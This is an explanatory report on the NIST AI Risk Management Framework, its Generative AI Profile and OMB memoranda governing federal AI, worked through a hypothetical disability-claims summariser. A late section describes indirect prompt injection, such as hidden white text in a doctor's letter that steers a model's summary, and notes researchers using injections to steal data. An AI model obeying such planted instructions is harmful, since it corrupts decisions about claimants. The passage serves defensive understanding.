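# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Its Generative AI Profile as Requirements for Government Systems That Inform Public Decisions

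## What are the NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to identifying and limiting the harm that artificial intelligence could do, written for organisations that build, buy or use it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in January 2023. In July 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile (the Profile), which applies the guide to systems that generate text, images or other content. Both documents are voluntary, but federal agencies, defence and intelligence bodies and US states have drawn on them in writing their own rules. Those rules apply to analytical systems, meaning those that produce findings, scores, forecasts or summaries that officials use to make decisions.

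NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and most of its work still concerns measurement. It calibrates instruments, supplies reference materials and publishes technical standards and guidelines, including widely used guidance on cybersecurity. NIST does not regulate AI, so it cannot order an agency or a company to follow the AI RMF or penalize those that ignore it.

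### Origin and scope

Through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the framework. In its roadmap, NIST describes its task as producing a "voluntary resource" for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. NIST started with a request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST reports on its *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page that the drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government. The text is general largely because it had to suit hospitals, banks and benefits offices alike.

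NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. A system that only gives advice can therefore meet this definition. A hypothetical example is the case-file summariser, a language model that reads disability-benefit files and drafts findings for the deciding official in 100,000 cases a year. The AI RMF applies to the model even though the official signs the decision.

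The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Suppose the summariser misdates a doctor's letter in one file in 50 and invents a medical finding in one file in 1,000. Over a year that makes 2,000 wrong dates and 100 invented findings. Wrong dates are twenty times as common, but they are the greater risk only if enough of them do real damage. Most may change nothing, while a few may push the start of a disability outside the period that qualifies for benefit. An invented finding can decide a claim by itself. NIST gives no formula for combining probability and consequences, and it warns that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk. Laboratory results may also differ from results in an office.

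### The four functions

NIST sorts the work of managing risk into four groups of activity, which it calls functions.

The Govern function concerns the organisation more than any single system. It covers who is responsible for AI risk, what training staff receive, how much risk the organisation will accept and whether it keeps an inventory of the AI it uses.

The Map function establishes what a particular system is for, who will use it, whom it affects and what could go wrong. This should give an organisation enough information to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with the system.

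Measure is the function for testing a system before deployment and regularly afterwards. NIST calls this testing TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation). It checks what the system does and whether it suits its purpose.

Under Manage, the organisation decides how to respond to the results. It can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and it needs a way to switch off a system that departs from its intended use. Manage also covers monitoring, appeals and incident handling.

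The order is flexible, but NIST expects most users to put Govern in place, start with Map and then move back and forth between the functions for as long as the system runs. The four functions are divided into 19 categories, which are divided into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a short numbered statement of an outcome.

The Profile's suggested actions follow the framework's numbering. Measure 2 is the framework's category on evaluating systems for the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its subcategory Measure 2.5 is the outcome that a system "is demonstrated to be valid and reliable", with documentation of how far its performance carries over to conditions other than those it was developed under. MS-2.5-003 is the Profile's third suggested action under Measure 2.5, which is to review and verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before deployment and during monitoring.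 NIST lists the risk this action addresses as confabulation, meaning confidently stated but false output (commonly called hallucination).

For the summariser, that chain ends with someone taking a draft finding that cites page 212 of a claimant's file, opening page 212 and checking that the page exists and supports the finding. The chain doesn't specify how many drafts to check, how many failures to tolerate or who should do the checking. NIST writes its subcategories as outcomes ("is demonstrated", "are documented") and mostly doesn't specify who must achieve them or who must be satisfied, so an agency that adopts Measure 2.5 has to name those people itself.

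A separate online Playbook offers further suggestions for the subcategories of the AI RMF. It is also voluntary, and NIST invites users to take what they need from it.

### The seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

The functions describe activities. What the activities are meant to achieve is a system with seven characteristics, which NIST takes partly from international standards.

| Characteristic | Meaning in the AI RMF | In the case-file summariser |
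|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of a specific use, and it keeps performing as required over a given time and under given conditions. | Draft findings match the file, for thick files and thin ones, in December as in January. |
| Safe | Under defined conditions the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. | A false finding does not cost a claimant the income that pays for treatment. |
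| Secure and resilient | The system resists unauthorised access and use, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events. | Instructions hidden in a submitted document do not steer the draft. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results. | A claimant can learn that a model drafted the finding and which official approved it. |
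| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system works and what its output means in context. | The official can see why the draft gives one medical report more weight than another. |
| Privacy-enhanced | The system's design protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting the data it uses. | One claimant's medical history does not surface in another's file. |
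| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation looks for harmful bias in data, in computation and in human judgement, and reduces it. | Errors are no more common for claimants whose records come from poorly equipped clinics. |

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. A summariser that guards its data perfectly, explains every step and treats all claimants alike could still misreport what their files contain, and the official would then be better off without it. An accurate system can also be insecure or unfair, so NIST treats accuracy as insufficient and lists "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" among the undesirable ones.

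Validity also depends on the task a model is used for. Evidence that a language model summarises news articles well does not establish that it can summarise disability files, where a single line in a hundred pages may decide the case. An agency that buys a well-tested commercial model still has to test it on its own task.

NIST's drawing also places accountability and transparency in a vertical box beside the other characteristics because they relate to all of them. Outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. NIST does not rank the other characteristics, which can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy can lower accuracy when data are sparse. Measurement can reveal such a conflict, but NIST leaves the choice to the organisation and asks only that it be open and justifiable.

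### What a profile is

A profile adapts the framework's functions, categories and subcategories to a particular setting, application or technology. NIST describes several kinds. An organisation can write a profile for a single use, such as hiring. It can also write one profile of how it manages AI now and another of how it wants to, then work to close the gaps between them. The Generative AI Profile is a cross-sectoral profile, which covers a technology or activity that many sectors share.

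The Profile's full title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST, 2024). It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and then lists suggested actions in tables. A public working group advised NIST on the content and confined itself to four subjects: governance, content provenance (the recorded origin and history of content), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure. The suggested actions mostly address those four, so a subcategory with few or no actions may still be important for generative systems. The Profile covers only risks for which evidence existed when it was written. It leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems, which later updates might cover.

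The Profile is cross-sectoral, so it does not cover disability law or the standard of proof in a benefits claim. An agency running the summariser would have to cover these itself, most naturally by writing its own profile for that use.

### No pass marks and no certificate

NIST deliberately set no maximum error rate or minimum score in either document. In its view, how much risk is acceptable depends on the context and the use, and may change as policies and norms do, so the AI RMF "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should follow existing legal or professional limits where they exist, and define a reasonable tolerance where they don't. It adds that the actions in the AI RMF are not a checklist, and that some organisations may choose to apply only some of the subcategories.

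That approach makes sense for a guide that has to cover both film recommendations and medical diagnosis. It also means that following the AI RMF is weak evidence of how well a system performs. One agency might accept an invented finding in one file in 1,000, and another in one file in 20. At 100,000 cases a year, the first would allow 100 such files and the second 5,000. Both could truthfully report that they had set a risk tolerance, measured against it and documented the result. NIST acknowledges part of this problem when it says that a risk management framework may not be "readily applicable" where nobody can yet settle what risk is tolerable.

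NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit in its advice on unacceptable risk. It says development and deployment should stop safely if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. The organisation still judges whether its system's risk has reached that level.

NIST does not certify systems or organisations against either document. A supplier that advertises a product as "NIST AI RMF compliant" is making its own claim, and a buyer has to ask which subcategories the supplier applied, what thresholds it used and what evidence it has. Part of the guidance becomes legally binding only when a statute, a contract or a government instruction requires it. One such instruction is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agencies' management.

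### Present status

NIST developed the AI RMF under an Act of Congress that remains in force. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, directed NIST to produce the Profile as a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST had already finished the Profile and has kept it in circulation. In June 2026 it was still on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* home page, which also carried a notice that the AI RMF "is being revised".

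The reasons for the revision are partly political. In a notice above the framework's online *Executive Summary*, NIST reports that the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Most of the AI RMF's content on reliability, records and human oversight lies outside those three subjects. The exception is Govern 3.2, which covers defining who does what when people oversee AI systems. It sits within Govern 3, a category about diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce, which is an obvious candidate for removal. If NIST deletes the category, it will have to move Govern 3.2 elsewhere or lose it, and any agency policy or contract that cites "Govern 3.2" will need correcting. The Profile may also be affected, because one of its twelve risks, information integrity,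 refers to large-scale misinformation campaigns, although the instruction as NIST reports it names only the AI RMF.

The size of the revision is unclear. Under NIST's numbering, a minor revision would produce version 1.1 and a major one would change the first digit. As of early December 2026, NIST had announced neither a version number nor a date, and no draft was publicly known. In the original text, NIST promised a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing version, releasing a concept note in April 2026 for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure.

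On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term covers the same technology, including modest systems, and does not imply superhuman abilities. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition.

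NIST adopted the term quickly. The day after the order, it updated its AI topic page, which is now headed "Super intelligence" but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In November it published a report on "SI incident management" and asked for comments on a draft about NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns measuring how much such systems add to what people can do.

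In the same month, NIST published a draft in a different number series, Special Publication 2400. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, with comments due by 18 December. It builds on what NIST now calls the "historical" AI 100-2 series and does not revise the AI RMF, which is numbered AI 100-1. NIST has not announced whether the revised framework will keep the number AI 100-1 or the words "artificial intelligence" in its title.

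## Which government systems must meet the requirements, and what makes them binding?

The AI RMF is voluntary for federal agencies, but they must follow M-25-21, OMB's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI. M-25-21 covers many of the same topics as the framework, but its strictest requirements apply only to what OMB calls high-impact AI. A good deal of the analysis that informs public decisions is not in that class.

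### From principles to a binding memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, two years before NIST finished the AI RMF. The order lists nine principles for civilian agencies (Federal Register, 2020), several of which resemble the characteristics that NIST later adopted. For example, agencies must ensure that their AI is accurate, reliable and effective, and that users and experts can understand its workings well enough. Each agency must also list its AI uses every year, and fix or retire any that are inconsistent with the order. The order does not mention NIST, but it directs agencies to keep using voluntary standards developed with industry.

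The principles included no tests, so an agency could call a system accurate without stating how accurate it was. The order also created no right that anyone could enforce in court.

Congress gave the policy a basis in statute. The AI in Government Act, passed later that month, directed OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on the use of AI and to update it periodically. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 made the annual inventory a statutory duty. It also told OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960 when writing its guidance, according to the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Because only Congress can remove a statutory duty, OMB still had to have a memorandum on AI after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

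The first such memorandum was OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. While OMB was drafting it, one commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI that broke the rules. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), OMB's response to comments, cited the two Acts and OMB's older power to set binding policy on how agencies manage information. Other commenters wanted OMB to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance, but OMB declined to commit to that in advance.

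The rules therefore bind agencies as instructions from the president's own office do. OMB can demand and review records and press an agency to comply, but a member of the public can't enforce the rules. A footnote in M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), states that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a benefit because of a bad AI summary would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional right to due process or the statute that governs benefit appeals.

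M-25-21 applies to nearly all executive agencies, including independent regulators that the 2020 order left out, and to AI that contractors develop or run for them. It does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

### Where OMB names NIST

M-24-10 mentioned NIST's work in two places but did not require agencies to use it in either. OMB encouraged agencies to add to the memo's minimum practices "as appropriate" from sources such as the AI RMF. It also encouraged agencies buying generative AI to include relevant NIST standards in their contracts. A few commenters had wanted OMB to incorporate the AI RMF itself, and OMB responded by pointing to this encouragement.

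In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have directed OMB to require agencies to use the AI RMF. Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues introduced a House version in January 2024. Neither bill reached a floor vote, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If either had become law, OMB could not have dropped the framework without Congress's agreement.

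OMB did drop it three months later, when M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. The new memo does not name NIST, but each of its seven minimum practices for high-impact AI closely resembles part of the AI RMF. OMB does not compare the two, so the right-hand column below matches them by subject.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | Closest AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the system against expected real-world outcomes and plan for its risks. | Measure 2.3, on performance in conditions like those of deployment |
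| AI impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk. | Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watch for falling performance and harmful effects once the system is in use. | Measure 2.4, on monitoring in production |
| Training and assessment | Teach operators to interpret and act on this particular system's output. | Map 3.4, on operators' proficiency |
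| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability that suit the use. | Map 3.5, on human oversight |
| Remedies or appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. | Measure 3.3, on reporting problems and appealing outcomes |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they report. | Govern 5.1, on feedback from outside the team |

OMB makes several of these duties conditional. Agencies must offer appeals "when appropriate", monitor "where feasible" and provide a fail-safe "when practicable", and each agency judges when those conditions hold. Like NIST, OMB sets no maximum error rate. An agency can therefore carry out all seven practices on a poor system and still have to decide whether it is good enough.

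### What changed between the two memoranda

M-25-21 changed many of the details of M-24-10 but kept its basic design, in which a defined class of AI must meet minimum practices or agencies must stop using it.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of AI | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", with extra practices for the latter | "High-impact" |
| When OMB presumes a listed use belongs to the class | The AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | The AI's output is a principal basis for the decision or action |
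| Who can find that a listed use does not belong | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |
| Notice to people affected | Required for rights-impacting AI when its use leads to an adverse decision | Not among the minimum practices |
| Choosing a human alternative | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable | Mentioned only for pilots |
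| Human review of a system in use | At least once a year and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The loss of notice weakens the right to appeal. A claimant who does not know that a model drafted the findings has little reason to ask whether the model misread the file. Other laws may still require an agency to explain a denial, but an explanation of the medical grounds need not mention the software.

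For analytical systems, the change in the presumption matters most. Previously, a tool that significantly influenced benefit decisions was presumed to be covered, and the Chief AI Officer had to justify excluding it. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. Agencies already have to answer that question to apply the definition, and it is the hardest part, so the presumption gives them little help. An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must still put the reasons in writing.

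### What makes a system high-impact

The definition of high-impact AI has two parts. The output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of six things:

1. a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
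3. their ability to obtain critical services or resources from the government;
4. people's health and safety;
5. public safety or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified information.

The four adjectives are alternatives, so an effect can count without being legally binding. Most decisions about an individual's benefits, job or immigration status would easily meet this part of the test.

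OMB also lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes are high-impact. Some concern physical danger, such as traffic control, industrial robots and hazardous chemicals. Others cover analysis that officials read before making a decision about a person: risk assessments in policing and immigration, medical diagnosis, fraud detection, hiring, and the adjudication of claims for critical federal benefits. Translation is also on the list when it directly informs an agency's decision. A use that is not on the list can still meet the definition of high-impact.

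### When output is "a principal basis"

OMB does not define "principal basis", but the word "a" before it implies that a decision can have more than one, so an agency can't exclude a system just by pointing to other evidence. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an official's signature doesn't determine whether a use is high-impact. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result.

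The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, has since offered a more detailed reading in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which tells agencies to ask what the justification for a decision actually rests on. When a model summarises an applicant's documents, the summary is generally not a principal basis, in OPM's view, if the official reads the documents, tests them against the requirements and gives reasons drawn from them. OPM considers the use high-impact if officials in practice approve the summaries without examining the record, even when the process formally includes a review step, or if an official rejects an applicant with written reasons that merely repeat the model's.

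OPM wrote this for hiring, in consultation with OMB, but describes it as its own view. Each agency still makes its own determination, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clarity of the guidance but objected that, under this reading, a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still escape the minimum practices. The main example was software that assesses candidates, summarises their applications and recommends what to do with them. OPM answers that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a tool. That is true, and it also means an agency loses less by accepting the label than some officials seem to fear.

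OPM's standard is demanding on paper, but it is hard to show that officials meet it. OPM wants assurance that an official would reach the same result from the source documents alone, and nobody can tell that from a file if the official read the summary first. A summary that opens with a claimant's missed appointments may affect how the official reads the next hundred pages. An agency could test for this by giving officials a sample of files without the summaries and comparing their decisions with those made using the summaries. OPM asks for sampling to establish that the tool is accurate, but even an accurate summary can largely determine the decision.

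### Waivers, pilots and switching a system off

An agency that accepts the high-impact label has two ways to avoid some of the practices. The first is a waiver. The Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its setting, that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it.

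As far as law and government-wide policy allow, agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and of each determination that a listed use is not high-impact, with the reasons. These summaries are one of the few places where an outsider can see why an agency did not apply the requirements to a system. But an agency has to write a determination only for uses in the fifteen listed categories. OMB does not require it to publish an explanation when it decides that an unlisted use does not meet the definition.

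The other way is to run the system as a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt in or out. OMB sets no maximum size or length. Running the case-file summariser on 500 files in one office for three months would plainly count as limited, but running it on half of the 100,000 annual cases for two years would be hard to defend. The exemption is new. M-24-10 treated pilots as a final stage of testing and did not exempt them from the practices.

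An agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function of a high-impact system that does not comply, unless it has a waiver or a pilot certificate. The duty covers only that function, so an agency could switch off the summariser's drafts and keep the electronic files. It would then need enough officials to read those files without the summaries. An agency that had cut staff because the summaries saved time might no longer be able to stop using them safely.

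### Analysis that shapes policy

Much government analysis never becomes a principal basis for any one decision. An agency may use a model to estimate how many people will claim a new benefit, and its leaders may weigh the estimate alongside legal advice, cost figures and political commitments. OMB recognises that AI can create risk even when it "merely informs" a decision, but the minimum practices apply to the estimate only if it becomes a principal basis for one. The agency must still list the use in its inventory, subject to the usual exceptions, and if the model is generative, OMB expects the agency to have a policy on generative AI.

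If the agency publishes the analysis, the Information Quality Act of 2000 also applies. In that act, Congress told OMB to issue guidelines on the quality of information that agencies release to the public. In M-25-21, OMB reminds agencies to follow those standards and cites its 2019 memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*.

The standards apply whether or not a computer produced the information. Agencies must ensure that what they publish is useful, objective and protected from tampering, and must let affected people ask for corrections. OMB sets stricter standards for "influential" information, which is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. In M-19-15, it told agencies to describe the data and methods behind influential analyses well enough for qualified outsiders to reproduce them. They should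 also release specialised computer code where law and policy allow. An agency has 120 days to answer a request for correction, unless the requester agrees to a longer period.

For some kinds of analysis this is stricter than M-25-21, which doesn't require that outsiders be able to reproduce a high-impact system's results. An agency that publishes a forecast from a commercial language model could find it hard to meet the older standard, because the supplier may alter or withdraw the model and the same prompt can produce different answers. The agency would at least have to keep the inputs and outputs and record the model's version.

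The Act covers only information that an agency disseminates to the public, so it doesn't apply to internal briefings. OMB's guidelines also exclude documents that belong to adjudications, such as a finding in a benefits case. An unpublished AI estimate that influences a policy without being a principal basis for it can therefore fall outside both the minimum practices and the Act. Enforcement is also weak, because a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

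### Systems that only follow written rules

OMB's definition of AI excludes any system "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". So a program that denies a claim because income exceeds a fixed limit is not AI under M-25-21, however many people it affects. M-24-10 had the same exclusion. When commenters asked OMB to cover all automated decision systems, it replied that these do not always rely on AI, and that it was following the definition in the statute that told it to write the memorandum.

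Michigan's experience is the best-known argument against drawing the line there. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. When the records did not match, it could spread a worker's pay for a quarter evenly over its weeks. For example, a worker might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and honestly claim benefits for the other seven. Spread evenly, the pay comes to about $462 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden that amount in every week of unemployment.

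MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, and not answering in time could lead to an automatic finding of fraud. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In total, roughly 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. (The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only findings.) The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But the 44% error rate is evidence that having people somewhere in the process did not make the findings reliable.

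The exclusion has a reasonable purpose, since without it agencies would have to assess every payroll program and online form as AI. Fixed rules are also easier to inspect than a trained model, and an auditor who read the pay-spreading rule could have predicted the false accusations. But M-25-21 makes no one responsible for reading it. Practices such as testing on real cases before launch might have caught the error, and they would have suited MiDAS as well as a language model. NIST's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include MiDAS, so a voluntary framework might have covered a system that the binding rules leave out.

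A federal system identical to MiDAS would not be subject to OMB's requirements because it only follows rules. MiDAS itself would be excluded for that reason and also because Michigan ran it, since OMB declined in 2024 to extend the requirements to federally funded programmes that states administer.

Stanciuc reported that a draft definition of "super intelligence" was due by 28 November 2026. It could change which systems M-25-21 covers only if OMB or Congress adopted it, because the memorandum takes its definition of AI from a 2018 statute.

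### Three systems classified

The case-file summariser is the easiest of three examples. It drafts findings for decisions on disability benefits, which affect access to critical government services. Adjudicating such benefits is also one of the fifteen categories. The agency's only argument for excluding the summariser would be that officials read every file themselves and treat the draft as an aid.

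The more time the agency claims to save on reading, the weaker its argument that the official's own reading supplies the justification. Suppose a full reading takes two hours. At 100,000 cases a year, that is 200,000 hours, the work of about 110 full-time officials. If the summariser cuts this to half an hour per case, the agency saves 150,000 hours because officials no longer read most of each file. Unless officials do read the whole record, the agency should treat the summariser as high-impact and apply all seven practices.

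A tool that sorts public comments on a proposed rule is harder to classify. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 comments, and the tool groups them by argument, sets aside near-duplicates and picks 2,000 as representative for staff to read. The rule may well affect health or civil rights, but the agency normally bases it on evidence and legal reasoning, so a tool that only organises the reading is probably not high-impact. That changes if the agency relies on the tool to conclude that nobody raised a particular objection, because the output then serves as a finding. A filter that discards comments might also fall under the presumed high-impact category for hiding or limiting protected speech.

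The agency has good reason to test the tool in either case. Courts can set aside a rule if the agency failed to respond to a significant comment, and the tool could easily group one engineer's warning about a safety flaw with form letters. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. If the agency publishes the tool's counts, such as 62% of comments opposing the rule, the Information Quality Act also covers those figures.

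The third system is an economic forecast used in a budget. A model that learns from past tax receipts counts as AI even if it is small, because OMB does not let agencies exclude a system for being too simple. A spreadsheet that applies formulas written by economists does not count. Most forecasts that use AI would still not be high-impact, because officials combine them with other estimates and with political choices, and they affect any person's access to a service only indirectly. A forecast that automatically triggered a cut in housing aid would be high-impact, because its output would be a principal basis for reducing access to a programme. A published budget forecast is also likely to be "influential" under the Information Quality Act, so the agency would have to give outsiders enough detail to reproduce it even if none of the seven practices applied.

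## What does the Generative AI Profile add for systems that write text?

OMB's minimum practices are the same for a model that scores applications and one that writes paragraphs, while the Profile deals specifically with generated content. It describes twelve risks and attaches 212 suggested actions to the AI RMF's subcategories. The list of risks is a good guide to how a text system can mislead an official, but the actions are less complete, especially on supervising a system that people use every day.

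### The twelve risks

The list includes risks that generative AI creates and older ones that it makes worse:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. **Confabulation:** confidently stated but false output.
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** output that threatens, incites or encourages self-harm or crime.
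4. **Data privacy:** leaks of personal data, or correct guesses at it.
5. **Environmental impacts:** the energy and other resources that models consume.
6. **Harmful bias or homogenization:** worse performance for some groups, or output that is too uniform.
7. **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, or growing attached to it.
8. **Information integrity:** content that blurs fact, opinion and fiction or hides uncertainty, including deliberate disinformation.
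9. **Information security:** easier cyberattacks, and new ways to attack the AI system itself.
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected works or exposure of trade secrets.
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** mainly sexual imagery of children or of adults who did not consent.
12. **Value chain and component integration:** third-party parts that nobody has vetted or can trace.

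An agency can quickly set aside some of these risks. The case-file summariser, for example, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Other risks can matter in less obvious ways. Disability files sometimes describe suicide attempts or assaults, and a filter against violent content could remove the fact that decides the claim from the summary. NIST suggests such filters in action MG-3.2-005, so an agency that uses one has to check what it removes.

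Confabulation and automation bias affect anyone who relies on generated text. NIST places automation bias, which is excessive deference to the system, under human-AI configuration. Four less familiar problems also matter for analysis.

### Information integrity

A summary can mislead even if it contains no false statements. Suppose a draft finding reads, "The claimant can sit for only 20 minutes," and cites page 88. An official who checks page 88 will find those words, but they are on a form that the claimant filled in two years ago, and no doctor has tested the statement since.

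NIST's description of trustworthy information, adapted from a 2022 White House research roadmap, would rule this out. High-integrity information "distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion, and inference", acknowledges uncertainty and shows how thoroughly it has been vetted. Readers can trace it to its original sources, follow its chain of custody and judge when it may go out of date.

A better draft would say that the claimant reported the limit in 2024, that the file contains no test of it, and that the latest medical examination predates that report. The official may reach the same decision, but would know that it relies on the claimant's own account. If the draft also concluded that the claimant could not do office work, it should label that conclusion as the model's inference.

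NIST then spends most of its discussion of this risk on public deception, such as a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. The actions have the same focus. NIST tags 73 of them with information integrity and only 18 with confabulation, yet none of the 212 includes a check that generated text separates fact from inference or states uncertainty. An agency has to build that check from the definition. The White House has ordered the removal of references to misinformation from the AI RMF. If NIST extends that change to the Profile, the definition could remain because it does not mention misinformation.

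### One model in many offices

Homogenisation means that a system's outputs are more alike than they should be. NIST warns that foundation models, the large general models on which suppliers build many products, can be "bottlenecks" that pass one fault to every product. A related problem is "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same model and so are prone to failing together.

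The damage can be large even if the model is no worse than the people it assists. Suppose 2,000 of the summariser's 100,000 files describe a condition that comes and goes, and officials reading unaided misjudge 5% of them, or 100 files. If their mistakes are independent, a second official who reviews those 100 files on appeal will get about 95 right. Suppose the model also misreads 100 of the 2,000. If the appeals office uses the same model, the model may misread most of the same 100 again, so the appeal would correct far fewer mistakes even though the first-round error rate is the same.

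A shared model also has advantages. Offices that use it are more likely to treat similar files alike, and one correction can fix a fault in all of them. But someone has to notice the fault first, and disagreement between offices, one of the usual signs of a fault, is less likely when they share a model.

NIST names monoculture in only one action, GV-1.3-005, where it suggests keeping a ranked list of risks that might include monoculture. NIST does not say in that action what an agency should do about the risk. One sensible response would be to have appeals staff read the file before they see any summary.

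The bias part of this risk also applies to summaries. NIST notes that a language model may perform less well in some languages and dialects, and that people may wrongly assume it works equally well for everyone. Claimants whose clinic records are in Spanish could then fare worse than if the agency had no summariser.

### Instructions hidden in a document

Prompt injection means altering the input to a generative system so that it behaves in ways its operator did not intend. An attacker can type an instruction into the system (a direct attack) or put it in material that the system is likely to read later (an indirect attack).

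Indirect attacks work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the document as text in the same input, and it cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from any in the document. A claimant, or someone acting for one, could add a line in white type to a doctor's letter that tells the model to report a severe impairment. The official would see an ordinary letter, but the software that extracts the text would pass the hidden line to the model with everything else. An opponent of the claim could use the same method to make the model understate the impairment.

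A document written in good faith can cause a similar problem. A doctor may write, "Please disregard my report of 3 March." The official needs to know the doctor wrote this, but a model that treated the sentence as a command might omit the March report.

NIST reports that security researchers have used indirect injections to steal data and run malicious code remotely. The harm an injection can do depends on what the system can reach. A summariser that can read only one file at a time can at worst produce a bad draft of that file, but one that can search every claimant's records might copy someone else's medical history into the draft. MS-2.7-007 is the only action that names prompt injection. It suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses, and leaves the choice of defences to the organisation.

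### Components that nobody can trace

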